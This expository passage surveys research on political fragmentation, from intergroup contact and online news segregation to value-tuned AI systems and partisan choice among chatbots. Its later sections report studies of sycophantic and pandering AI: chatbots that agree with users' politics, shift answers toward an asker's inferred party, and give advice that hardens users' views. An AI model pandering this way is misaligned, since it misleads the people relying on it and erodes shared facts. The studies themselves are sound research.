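Surveys that question the same people repeatedly come closer to ordinary life. In *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 31 such datasets covering 33,348 people. Contact appeared to change attitudes when they used the usual method, which tests whether contact predicts later attitudes after adjusting for earlier ones. They found no effect when they used models that account more fully for lasting differences between people, such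 as an authoritarian outlook that discourages both contact and warmth.

One of these models compares people with their own average, so it measures what happens when someone has more contact than usual. If a woman has had plenty of contact every year for 40 years in a mixed neighborhood, the model removes the effect of that steady contact along with the effect of her personality. The finding is evidence against the idea that a little more everyday contact soon changes minds, but it doesn't show that decades of living together have no effect.

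School assignments provide better evidence on longer exposure, because they can mix children for years whether or not they want to meet. Gautam Rao (2019) studied elite private schools in Delhi after the government made them admit poor children. Rich pupils with poor classmates became more generous and less likely to discriminate against poor children in general. Mousa cites this as an exception to the pattern in Iraq, where tolerance did not extend beyond the soccer field.

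Mousa's other exception comes from Charlotte, North Carolina, where the school district redrew its boundaries after race-based busing ended. Stephen Billings, Eric Chyn and Kareem Haggag (2020) compared children who had lived on opposite sides of the new lines. White pupils assigned to schools with a minority share ten percentage points higher were 2 percentage points less likely to register as Republicans later, a drop of 12 percent. The effect is modest, and party registration is a poor measure of tolerance. But the result suggests that racially separate schools can add to political separation in voter records years after parents chose where to live.

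## Browsing data and field experiments on online news

Readers can leave a news website with one click, without selling a house or changing a child's school. If easy exit splits people into camps, the split should be visible in online news. Online news is also the nearest precedent for AI models, which people can switch between almost as easily.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that the internet would divide its users. He expected that people would "restrict themselves to their own points of view" (quoted in Gentzkow and Shapiro) and lose the chance encounters with other opinions that newspapers and city streets provide. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that companies such as Google and Facebook had begun to make this choice for their users, by showing each person whatever software predicted that person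 would click. Users might therefore not know that they were no longer seeing the other side's news.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguished epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear the other side, from echo chambers, where people may hear it but have learned to distrust it. Writers on the subject often confuse the two. Someone in a bubble may reconsider after hearing the missing arguments, while someone in an echo chamber may take the same arguments as proof that outsiders lie. A more varied news feed would therefore help people in bubbles more than people in echo chambers.

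### What people read

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared online news in 2009 with other media and with the people Americans know. The table gives the isolation index for each, which measures how much more conservative the average conservative's surroundings are than the average liberal's. Most figures come from their 2010 working paper, but those for magazines and local newspapers are later figures given by the Benton Institute.

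| Source of news or contact | Isolation index (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Coworkers | 16.8 |
| Neighbors | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Online news was more segregated than television but much less so than family or friends, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that it had become more segregated since 2004.

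The gap between websites and personal contacts is probably smaller than it looks. Website visitors described their own politics, whereas the figures for friends and neighbors come from a survey that asked people how many they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. That question leaves out anyone with milder views, and people may also assume that their friends agree with them. If Americans met random residents of their own ZIP codes, the index would be 9.4, only slightly higher than for online news.

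The online figure was low because most visits went to a few large sites with fairly mixed audiences, and because people who read extreme sites also read many others, including mainstream ones. Visitors to the website of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site. Visitors to MoveOn, a liberal activist site, were more likely to have visited Fox News.

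Andrew Guess (2021) found much the same in browsing records from 2015 and 2016. Most Democrats and Republicans had moderate news diets that overlapped heavily, while a small group of partisans produced much of the traffic to slanted sites.

Flaxman, Goel and Rao looked at how some 50,000 regular news readers reached each article. The articles people reached through social media and search engines were more partisan than those they reached by going straight to a news site, but also included more from the side they disliked. Suppose a liberal reads only the Herald, and then a social media feed brings her nine articles from sites further to the left and one from the conservative Courier. Her reading becomes more liberal on average, even though it now includes a conservative source. Most reading in the study still came from direct visits to mainstream sites, which limited both effects.

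Facebook looks far more segregated. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analyzed data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Segregation was high in the political news that users' friends, pages and groups posted, higher in what the feed displayed, and higher again in what users clicked, liked or shared. Conservatives had a large set of sources that few liberals saw, with no equivalent on the left. Those sources carried most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated false.

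### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count, since counting by website can miss sorting among stories. González-Bailón and colleagues counted individual stories as well as sites, and found more segregation among the stories. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked for this by examining two days when most people were probably reading about the same event, the Virginia Tech shooting in 2007 and the presidential election in 2008. The index was no higher than usual on those days. This result is reassuring about major events, but it is weak evidence about which opinion pieces people read on an ordinary day.

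The platforms also work differently. A newspaper's home page shows everyone roughly the same stories, while Facebook's software selects from what a user's friends and groups have posted. The Facebook study covers political news on a single platform, so someone with a very one-sided feed could still have a mixed news diet overall. Pariser's prediction has less support elsewhere, since studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations found little evidence of filter bubbles.

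### Changing the feed

In the fall of 2020, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with Meta on more than 23,000 Facebook users. For three months, they cut the content that some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They detected no effect on users' dislike of the other party, how extreme their opinions were, or their belief in false claims. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that reducing reshared posts also left polarization unchanged.

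Talking may matter more than reading. The same review describes a British experiment in which people discussed immigration on Zoom. Like-minded groups became more extreme in their opinions and more hostile toward the other side, while mixed groups became less hostile.

Facebook may also have already influenced people before Nyhan and colleagues changed anything. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this idea on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow in order of time, and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

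Switching on the algorithm for people who had been using the chronological feed made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it changed none of these opinions.

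Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations. Some users began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched to a chronological feed. If that is right, experiments that switch an algorithm off, including one in Meta's 2020 project, can't show that it never had an effect. The main reason for doubt is that only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen it over the default, so they may react differently to an algorithm than other users do.

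This shows that a source can affect opinion, but it is only partly evidence of fragmentation. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone and did not make people dislike the other party more. But opinion seemed to shift among Republicans and independents while Democrats barely moved, which would widen the gap between the parties on the issues. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference.

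Hostile posts do seem to affect partisan dislike. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed made people about two degrees colder or warmer toward the other party, on a 100-degree scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts and also found reduced polarization. So the tone of a feed may matter more than its political balance, which is what Nyhan and colleagues changed.

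### Changing the source

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some regular Fox News viewers to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead. The study covered 763 people who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Fortune (2022). CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that 92 percent called themselves Republicans.

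PolitiFact reports that after four weeks, the CNN group knew more about Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. They were also somewhat more critical of Trump, but did not become typical CNN viewers. Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as networks selectively reporting information that helps their side.

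In Nguyen's terms, these viewers had been at least partly in a bubble, since people in a complete echo chamber would have dismissed what CNN told them. CNN had always been a few channels away, but easy exit doesn't give people a reason to use other sources. When the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to their old habits and the effects largely faded.

In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks became less polarized on political issues, but they also knew less about the news.

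### Leaving one platform for another

About a third of American adults have left an online community, most often because they lost interest (Gottfried, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*, 2026). Most online exit, like most house moves, therefore has little to do with rules. The departures from Twitter are a better test of exit over rules, because Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022 and changed how it was run. Bluesky, one of the alternatives, grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December (*Who Belongs Together?*, 2026).

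Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, tracked 276,431 academics on Twitter and found that 18 percent had opened a Bluesky account by December 2024. The rate was 31 percent in the arts and humanities and 13 percent in medicine and health. Among the topics studied, posting about Twitter itself, affirmative action and artificial intelligence most strongly predicted opening an account. The largest wave of new accounts came with the US election that November. Politics and dissatisfaction with Twitter probably both played a part.

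People also moved to Bluesky because their contacts did. To separate this influence from the tendency of similar people to act alike, Quelle and colleagues used a Brazilian court order that blocked X in August 2024. The order pushed Brazilian academics toward Bluesky, so the researchers could check whether their contacts in other countries followed. They also matched similar users day by day and estimated that a contact's move roughly doubled a person's chance of joining within a day. The effect faded within a week. A simple comparison would have overstated peer influence about tenfold.

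Few of these academics left X entirely. By early 2025, 18.6 percent of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, or about 3 percent of the whole group. About 9 percent of the group had deleted their X accounts without joining Bluesky. A user can keep accounts on two platforms, but a household can't easily live in both Highfield and Lowfield, so exit separates people less on platforms than it does in towns.

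### Whether the audiences became more uniform

The new platforms are politically lopsided. Among Bluesky users who shared at least five links to rated websites, 75 percent leaned left and 7 percent leaned right, according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025). Truth Social, launched by Trump's media company in 2022, leans about as heavily to the right.

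In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 elections. Combined, the users of X and Bluesky in 2024 looked much like the users of Twitter in 2020, as if one mixed audience had split between the two platforms. Of 6,786 people who posted on Twitter in both periods, 96 percent of those on the left and 87 percent of those on the right stayed on the same side. This suggests that X changed mainly because different people were posting, not because people switched sides.

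The platforms also have fewer sources in common. A rating service classed 80 percent of the rated news links on Truth Social as questionable, for reasons such as extreme bias or conspiracy theories, compared with 3 percent on Bluesky. On X the share rose from 18 to 30 percent between the two elections. Di Martino and colleagues did not follow people from one platform to another and make no causal claim.

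X has become more politically mixed. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) used national election surveys and weighted people by how often they posted. On this measure, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 56 percentage points in 2020. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 73 points. The platform's users were still slightly more Democratic than Republican, but many Democrats had stopped posting and kept reading. A Democrat who stayed probably sees more posts from Republicans than before.

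Törnberg also found that smaller platforms, taken together, shifted from leaning Republican to leaning Democratic. He infers that some Republicans returned to X from sites like Truth Social while Democrats moved to sites like Bluesky. If so, people were moving to platforms whose rules and users they preferred, much as Tiebout would expect. But the surveys questioned different people each time, so they can't show whether any individual switched platforms.

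These lopsided platforms reach few people. According to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), 2 percent of American adults regularly got news on Truth Social in August 2026 and 1 percent on Bluesky, compared with 10 percent on X and 40 percent on Facebook. Törnberg reports a larger move away from social media altogether, as the share of people aged 65 and over who used none rose by about 12 points in four years.

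### Slow and society-wide effects

The feed experiments lasted from ten days to about six months, which is too short to detect a slow change. If a source made its users 0.2 degrees colder toward the other party each month, the change would be 0.6 degrees after three months, which an experiment could easily miss, but 24 degrees after ten years. The effect could also level off after a few weeks, and nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

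Experiments also change only some people's feeds. If politicians take harder positions because angry posts attract attention, those politicians affect the control group too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal that harm.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, found that over about 20 years polarization rose twice as much among Americans aged 65 and over as among those under 40, although the older group used social media much less. This is some evidence against the idea that the internet polarizes mainly the people who use it. The internet could still have influenced older people indirectly, through politicians and television hosts who were responding to an online audience.

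An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If a source makes 5 percent of its users 20 degrees colder toward the other party and leaves the rest unchanged, the average moves by only one degree. Such an effect is most likely to appear among Guess's small group of partisans, who read far more slanted news than anyone else, but an experiment on ordinary users would include few of them.

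## Studies of people choosing and using politically tuned AI

A company that releases one AI model worldwide has to decide how the model will talk about abortion, guns and religion, and many users will dislike the result. Some researchers would handle this much as Tiebout handled local taxes, by letting people choose among many systems. They propose value-tuned AI systems, whose answers a developer, a community or a single user has shaped to fit particular values.

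### The case for many systems

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would come to agree on a single ethics. They compare society to a quilt in which each community keeps its own norms, while courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold the patches together. Communities would adjust AI systems to fit their norms, and many separate bodies would share oversight. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), describes a system in which users could personalize their own AI within limits, communities and app developers would have more influence, and governments would set standards for everyone.

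Some of these plans explicitly include exit. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) gives an example from computer games, where a community of bankers might train the model that plays bankers. Members who disliked the result could split off as "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want groups to be free to "fork and exit", so that no group's values have to dominate a shared model. They imagine a market where a parent buys a homeschooling package from a nonprofit and adds it to a general-purpose model.

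Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* for tailoring models to individuals. Developers usually train a model on the combined preferences of many raters. If 60 percent of raters like blunt answers and 40 percent want caveats, the model learns to be blunt with everyone, and the minority loses every time, as does Muldoon's group with 30 percent of the votes.

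The political economist Andrew Hall told Stanford GSB that separate models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. But he asked whether it is good for people to choose an AI that "only tells you things you already believe".

Switching AI systems costs less than moving house, a user can keep two systems at once, and switching doesn't shrink any town's tax base. The main worry is epistemic fragmentation, and some supporters of personalized AI share it. Gârbacea concedes that "shared reality and common knowledge may erode" if everyone uses a differently personalized system. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and difficulty could vary freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy would be the same for everyone. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about isolated silos,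 and suggest common technical protocols so that differently tuned AI agents can deal with each other. Even with such protocols, the agents' users could still believe different things.

Supporters also disagree about whether facts can be separated from values. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can settle some disputes. But they argue that standards of evidence vary between communities as other norms do, so they don't assume that people will come to agree even on what others call facts. Bounded personalization needs a line between facts and values that both sides will accept. Researchers can partly test whether it can work by studying whether people accept the same facts from systems with opposite politics.

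A single shared model has drawbacks too. Gârbacea cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The writers' beliefs may not have changed along with their essays.

### Whether people sort by party

Politically distinct chatbots already exist. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested five mainstream chatbots and two overtly political ones. It noted that newer models on conservative social media sites were dividing the market, though these models performed unevenly.

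The best experiment on how people choose between AI models is by Michael Heseltine and colleagues (2026), whose results Törnberg and colleagues report. They asked 1,884 Americans to judge answers from four models and later to choose one for a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw the models' brand names and others saw neutral labels. The partisan gap in model choice rose from 10.3 points to 19.9 in the paid task, so paying for accuracy did not make people set politics aside. The payment may not have caused the increase, however, because participants had also seen more of the models' answers by then.

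Overall, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25 percent expected if people chose among four models at random. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply that about 65 percent returned when the brands were hidden and 77 percent when they were visible. Brand names therefore seem to strengthen loyalty, but most of it remains when they are hidden. Some of that loyalty may reflect satisfaction with the answers.

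People also sort by party outside the laboratory. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that users of X made to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity's. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and Grok, like Perplexity, was more likely to rate the Republicans' posts inaccurate.

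When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and 13.6 percent of the time one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. Much of the disagreement between the bots may therefore come from difficult claims and ordinary mistakes rather than politics.

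Other evidence suggests that many people would prefer a neutral model. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. Hall writes in Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that supporters of both parties liked neutral answers best and answers that leaned toward the other side least.

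If so, a company that wants the largest audience should make its model neutral. But Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that participants rated anonymous answers, so they couldn't react to a company or its owner. People who say they are interested in a neutral model also may not use it every day.

Surveys show only small partisan differences in AI use. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup data on American workers, reports that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Controlling for education made the difference statistically insignificant, and also controlling for occupation and industry reversed it. In a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year.

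These figures don't show which AI models each party uses. The Axios poll found only a one-point partisan gap in the reputation of Anthropic, which makes Claude, even though the company had recently clashed with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A partisan split in Anthropic's general reputation therefore probably doesn't explain why Democrats were more likely to choose Claude in Heseltine's experiment.

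### Fact-checkers of the left and right

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from ... Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether people accept facts from an AI with opposing politics. They built two bots on GPT-5.1. They instructed the left bot to express liberal principles and let it search only left-leaning news sites, and they gave the right bot the conservative equivalents. Both bots also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

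The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They rated each headline again after questioning a bot about it. Half the headlines were false, and half of each kind favored Democrats. In one study, 412 people used each of two bots for four headlines. In the other, 293 people picked one bot for all eight, after seeing examples of the news outlets each bot would use.

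Given that choice, 88.8 percent of liberals and three-quarters of moderates took the left bot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives took the right one. In a population split equally between liberals and conservatives, with no moderates, these choices would produce an isolation index of about 30 percentage points, roughly what Gentzkow and Shapiro found for trusted friends. The comparable figure for the paid task in Heseltine's experiment is only about 4 points, which falls between Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures for cable news and magazines.

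The difference probably comes largely from the options participants were given. Heseltine's participants chose among general-purpose systems that differ in many ways. In the study by He and colleagues, participants chose between two bots that differed only in their politics, one with a list of outlets like Mother Jones and the other with a list of outlets like Breitbart. There was no neutral bot, which many people might have preferred. The result shows how people choose when politics is the only difference they can see, and a market of openly value-tuned systems would be closer to that situation than today's market is.

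People's trust generally moved in the direction of the bot's verdict, as the table shows.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, bots assigned | Average change in trust, bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, bot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
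| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, bot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts from bots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, whether or not the bot shared the user's politics. The study that assigned bots to users found one exception. When a true headline favored the side the user opposed, trust rose less if the bot seemed politically distant from the user than if it seemed moderate. The bots' perceived politics did not affect how much they reduced trust in false headlines.

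This is encouraging for bounded personalization, because two systems with opposite politics could still move people toward the same facts. But people also believed wrong verdicts, so the benefit depends on accuracy. If a bot labeled 90 percent of true headlines correctly and called the rest false, trust in true headlines would rise by about 0.88 points (0.9 × 1.09 − 0.1 × 1.02), based on the averages from the study with free choice. If the bot were right only half the time, the gain would be about 0.04 points.

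Both bots were usually accurate, but the right bot was somewhat less so, labeling between 80 and 86 percent of true headlines correctly, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left bot. Conservatives who chose the bot closer to their politics therefore tended to get slightly worse information. A real partisan product might be even less accurate, since its maker could leave out the fact-checking sites. He and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT, without live web search, labeled only 15 percent of true headlines as true.

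The researchers also found a small sign of fragmentation. Before using the bots, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After receiving correct verdicts from bots they had chosen themselves, conservatives trusted these headlines slightly less than liberals did. The researchers reported no such gap when they assigned the bots. This comes close to a direct test of epistemic fragmentation, but the two studies used different people, and nobody checked whether the gap lasted.

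A famous brand may provoke more resistance than these unnamed bots did. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But participants' responses split by party when they knew that a check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity.

AI models can also influence political decisions that have no correct answer. The University of Washington describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Supporters of both parties who used a biased version tended to move toward its politics. If people could choose their version and mostly picked one that shared their politics, the same influence would push the parties apart.

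### When an AI takes the user's side

An AI system can reinforce a user's opinions without having fixed political views. A sycophantic model, meaning one that tends to tell people what they seem to want to hear, can agree with both liberals and conservatives.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them on political topics to ones that challenged them. After short conversations with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. Challenging chatbots had the opposite effect, but people saw them as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased. This makes exit a poor safeguard, since users may leave a system that would correct them for one that flatters them.

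The result resembles what happened in the Colorado discussion groups, where opinions hardened among people who agreed. But a person talking alone with an AI has no group to compare opinions with, so one-sided arguments are a more likely cause.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people consult AI models about personal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In Hirschman's terms, trying to repair a relationship is a form of voice, so an AI that always takes the user's side could make exit from friendships and families more likely. But the researchers measured what people intended to do, and some may have made up with the other person anyway.

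Longer trials are rare. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that had no information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a survey. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and how much they told the AI about themselves.

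The trial provides little evidence about political fragmentation. Participants discussed topics such as setting boundaries, and the AI adapted to their personal history rather than their party. After a pilot study, the researchers told all three versions not to heighten emotions, an instruction that a commercial product might lack. They designed the trial to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones that would build up over time. The trial also covered only five days, while people may use an AI model for years.

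A study closer to politics, summarized by Akbulut and colleagues, found that tailoring arguments to a person's background or opinions made an AI only slightly more persuasive, and that the choice of model, training methods and rhetorical strategy mattered more. A politically neutral system could therefore still change many people's minds if its developer made it persuasive.

### Changing minds and bridging divides

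Persuasive AI can help people give up false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked people to tell an AI why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the AI then answered their specific reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, even though conspiracy believers are often thought to be the hardest people to persuade. The result suggests that some of them had never heard a detailed answer to their own arguments, which in Nguyen's terms would put them partly in a bubble as well as an echo chamber.

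But Costello and colleagues (2026) also found that an AI told to argue for conspiracy theories could increase belief in them as effectively as one told to argue against them could reduce it. When the AI was also told to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at this. The result supports holding every system to the same standard of accuracy, but a developer or community that rejects the standard could leave out that instruction.

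An AI can also stand in for people whom users rarely meet. In the experiments in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), talking with a bot that played an ordinary supporter of the other party reduced Americans' hostility toward that party. The researchers later revised the bot's instructions so that it would not claim to be human and would sound less like a pundit. The bot may still have been more patient than a typical partisan, so a real conversation could disappoint users.

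Other researchers have used AI as a mediator. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) gathered small groups in Britain to discuss divisive issues. An AI used each person's written opinion to draft a statement the group might support, then revised it based on their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) had an AI suggest more considerate wording to people discussing gun control online. The conversations improved, but people did not change their views on policy.

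Mediation works only if both sides accept help from the same system. Tessler's participants didn't have to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing mediator. If each side came to trust only its own AI, the two sides would first have to agree on which one to use, and the partisan reaction to Grok's name suggests that this could be difficult.

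## Tests of whether AI systems grow apart or alike

A town's taxes may change once new residents arrive and vote. An AI model can also change with its users if its developer trains it on their feedback. If Democrats and Republicans pick different models, as they did in Heseltine's experiment, each model could come to suit its own users better and attract more people like them. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral. Other writers instead expect AI to bring people's views of the facts closer together.

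### Two copies, two audiences

Törnberg and colleagues began with two identical copies of a model and 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and simulated users marked the best and worst. Each simulated user always preferred the answer most popular among real survey respondents from the same party. One copy learned from a group of users that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from a group that was 90 percent Republican.

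The researchers then tested the copies on 160 new questions that also divided the parties. Over five runs, the two copies of each model chose different answers an average of 12 percent of the time for Mistral-7B, 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 41 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave the more Democratic answers on average. The effect could also spread to other topics. When training left out a whole issue area, such as foreign policy, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34 to 40 percent of questions about it, depending on the prompt. With the other two models, disagreements on the missing areas followed party lines less reliably.

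The experiment shows that feedback can divide models, but its conditions were extreme. Few real audiences are split 90 to 10, and the simulated users voted as blocs. If 55 percent of Republicans favored a policy, every simulated Republican favored it. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions.

Commercial training also works differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that developers write rules about what counts as a good answer, and annotators apply them when they rank a model's responses. An audience can shift a model's politics only to the extent that the company also trains on that audience's feedback, and companies disclose little about this.

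### When small differences grow

To see what happens over many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models. Each has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, and the models start close to 0. In each round, a user at position x gives a model at position z the score

score = −α × |x − z|

and is more likely to choose a model with a higher score. The larger α is, the more politics matters to the choice. Each model then moves:

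new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average position in the feedback from the model's current users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back toward the center.

If the audience never changed, the model would stop moving when the two pulls canceled out, that is, when η(f − z) = λz. Its resting point would be

z* = ηf ÷ (η + λ)

For an audience that is 90 percent right-leaning, f is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.32. With η at 0.05, the model settles at 0.27 if λ is 0.01 and at 0.16 if λ is 0.05. A 60 to 40 audience, which is closer to what Heseltine's experiment suggests, gives an f of 0.08, and the model settles at 0.07 with the weaker pull (λ = 0.01).

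But audiences do change as models move, and that is what could produce a spiral. A simpler case with two models, at z and −z, and all users at either 0.4 or −0.4 shows when it would. The right-hand model's audience then has an average position of 0.4 × tanh(αz), which is close to 0.4αz while z is small. Putting this in place of f in the update rule shows that a small difference between the models grows only if

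0.4 × α > 1 + λ/η

With η at 0.05, α must be above 3 if λ is 0.01 and above 5 if λ is 0.05.

Heseltine's results are compatible with the models growing either apart or alike. The 20-point partisan gap in the paid task implies an α of about 4 if people saw the models as 0.05 to either side of the center, and about 2 if they saw them as 0.10 to either side. With the weaker pull and an α of 4, the two models would drift to about 0.26 on either side, with audiences split 89 to 11. With an α of 2, they would come back together. Plausible settings in the full simulation also produce both outcomes. A habit of returning to the same model makes a spiral more likely, while randomly reassigning feedback among the models largely prevents one, even if users still choose by politics.

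The simulation assumes that users respond to the differences that training creates, and nobody has shown that they do. Heseltine's participants chose among commercial models that differ in many ways besides politics. Törnberg and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between the two trained copies without telling them which is which.

### One model, different answers

A company could keep Democrats and Republicans on the same model by letting it answer them differently. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether models would do this by training them on an even mix of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each user's party stated. Changing the stated party then changed Mistral's answers on 19 to 24 percent of questions and Qwen's on only 3 to 4 percent. Mistral's copies had also diverged least in the earlier experiment, which hints that tailoring answers to the user's party may partly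 take the place of divergence, but there was only one run per model.

Commercial models already tailor their answers to suit the asker. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 divisive survey questions to six models. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up right of center. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent. On a finer measure of how closely the answers matched each party's, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift.

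The models had less room to move left, which may be only part of the explanation. When asked to describe a person who had posed a question without introducing themselves, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. They picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time when asked which one that person wanted to hear. Some of the left-wing bias that audits find may therefore come from models adjusting their answers to suit the auditor.

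Users seldom state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot can pick up hints. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested this by having AI-generated personas discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. If they treat real users this way, people could lose a shared set of facts even if no one switches models.

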